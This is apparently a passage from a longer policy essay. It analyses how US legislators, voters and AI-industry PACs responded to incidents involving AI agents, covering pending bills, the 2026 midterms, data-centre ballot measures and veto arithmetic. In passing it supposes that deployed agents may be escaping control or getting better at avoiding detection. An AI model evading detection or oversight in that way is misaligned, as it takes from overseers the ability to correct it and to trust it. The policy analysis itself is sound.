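After 138 days, no legislature is known to have imposed a binding duty on frontier developers because of the incidents, although several bills were proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, one from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy. A third, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely.

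A delay of less than five months is not especially long for legislation. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the drug deaths of 1937, whereas OpenAI's agents had killed nobody. The delay therefore doesn't refute Garfinkel, but developers kept releasing models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and a successor by early December.

Governments move faster when they already have the power they need, as the US Commerce Department did in two cases that required no new law. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to be a Chinese asset. Lau and colleagues report that the department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted foreign companies on 23 November, 25 days later. The company had already been accused of helping China obtain banned chips,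 so the department had more grounds for acting than one article. The department's order against Fable 5 had taken three days.

A slow response also gives Carlsmith's second reason more time to take effect. If few new incidents come to light in 2027, developers may have fixed the problem, or their agents may have become better at avoiding detection. Legislators would feel less urgency in either case.

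### What voters were objecting to

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, and say voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 40 of 41 passed. Ohio's measure banned data centre construction, and Maine's imposed a 180-day moratorium.

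The 56% is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the NBC News exit poll question was about data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The figure combines the 23% who called data centres crucial with the 33% who called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76% would oppose a new one in their own community. Other issues mattered more. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and perceived corruption, and AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* adds the war with Iran.

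In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in The Conversation, opponents of local data centres were asked to explain their opposition in their own words.

| What people mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Damage to their quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

One respondent in the distrustful group wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which is close to asking for a safety case. But distrust of the industry can equally be about jobs or billionaires. The survey has no separate figure for fear of losing control of AI, and that fear can't be more than a small part of what people volunteered.

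Voters may still have used data centres, one of the few visible parts of the AI industry, to express a wider unease. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which links the growing concern partly to a series of AI-enabled hacks. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their livelihoods and of rising energy prices, but did not mention agents escaping control.

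A company could satisfy these voters by paying for its own electricity, saving water and building far from any town, but its agents' alignment would be as doubtful as before. Local bans on new data centres do little about agents that already exist, because existing data centres keep running and companies can build new ones in other states. If enough states passed such bans, they might slow the growth of computing power, but they would not regulate how anyone uses it.

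Congress has noticed that the costs of data centres get more public attention than AI agents of doubtful alignment. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from those costs. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, although the vote was procedural and some senators may have cared mainly about permits. No bill on agents of doubtful alignment has received similar support.

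Majorities favour rules for AI when pollsters ask about them directly. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58% of American adults worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Both results combine several worries, and they show what people prefer when asked rather than what decides their vote.

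### Money on both sides

The AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections but was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network funded by investors including Marc Andreessen and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed candidates who wanted light federal rules in place of state rules. Public First backed candidates who favoured stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the groups as independent of them.

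| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

NDTV Profit reports win rates of 85% and 59% for the two groups, but notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. The rates are therefore a poor measure of either group's influence.

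Leading the Future had its biggest success in a Manhattan congressional primary. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat might discourage other politicians from writing similar laws. But Wiener won a House seat with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

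Voters often could not tell that AI policy was at stake. Leading the Future planned from the start to run advertisements about jobs or immigration that might not mention AI, and both networks ran generic advertisements. One in Utah quoted Trump's praise of the incumbent. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the two networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. The November results are therefore weak evidence that voters chose between two approaches to AI safety.

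Anthropic supported state AI laws and funded candidates who favour strict rules, but the federal draft its lobbyists promoted in October would preempt some state laws, as Charlie Bullock complains in Common Dreams. Amodei has since written that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections than federal law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

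### What the new Congress could pass

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can still veto its bills. Just before the election, he told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". He was talking about Democratic bills in general. On AI, he has revoked Biden's order, attacked state laws and opposed global rules, but his administration cut off access to Fable 5 and persuaded six companies to sign the Accord. He seems to object more to standing rules than to government intervention.

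Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican senators to send Trump a bill in the first place.

Some Republicans are interested in binding rules. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and a new AI safety caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and a Republican as one of its three chairs. But Lori Trahan has been strengthening the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. A stronger bill could stop more agents of doubtful alignment but may attract fewer of the votes it needs to pass.

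Democrats also disagree about who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers, lost the party leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. Without a special committee, a bill on agents could pass through several committees, each with reasons to change or delay it.

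Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Democrats and allied groups have indicated they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenas could reveal much more about what developers knew, and when, but they can't stop an agent from being used.

The first new federal AI law may well restrict chip exports. Crowell & Moring think Congress could pass such limits before the session ends, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so supporters of the limits wouldn't have to win a separate vote on AI. Supporters of rules for agents could try the same route in 2027.

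A law would also take time to start working. SB 53 came into force three months after Newsom signed it, and the RAISE Act takes effect about a year after Hochul signed it. If Congress passed a law in June 2027 with a similar delay, its duties would begin between September 2027 and June 2028, about 14 to 23 months after the Hugging Face break-in. An emergency power could start sooner, because the government would need less preparation to issue an order than a company would need to arrange audits. But the FRONTIER Act would give that power to the commerce secretary, so until January 2029 a Trump appointee would decide whether to use it.

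### States and the price of a federal law

State governments may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general could sue developers under existing consumer or nuisance law, as California's attorney general did.

Whether new state laws survive depends on the kind of preemption Congress chooses. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling displaces stricter ones too. Trahan's rewritten bill would set a floor, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. OpenAI wants AI regulated only at the federal level, which implies something closer to a ceiling. The practical case for one national rule is sound, because a developer trains a model once for the whole country and gains nothing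 from reconciling 50 sets of paperwork. But this case supports a ceiling only if the national rule is good, and Congress could pass a poor one.

Trump has wanted federal preemption of state AI laws since 2025, so it is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for his signature. A deal that combined preemption with a federal power to halt an agent might still be an improvement, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give state officials no such power. If states got only federal reporting duties in return, they would give up the chance to pass a ban like the one in SB 1047, and no federal official would gain the power to impose one.
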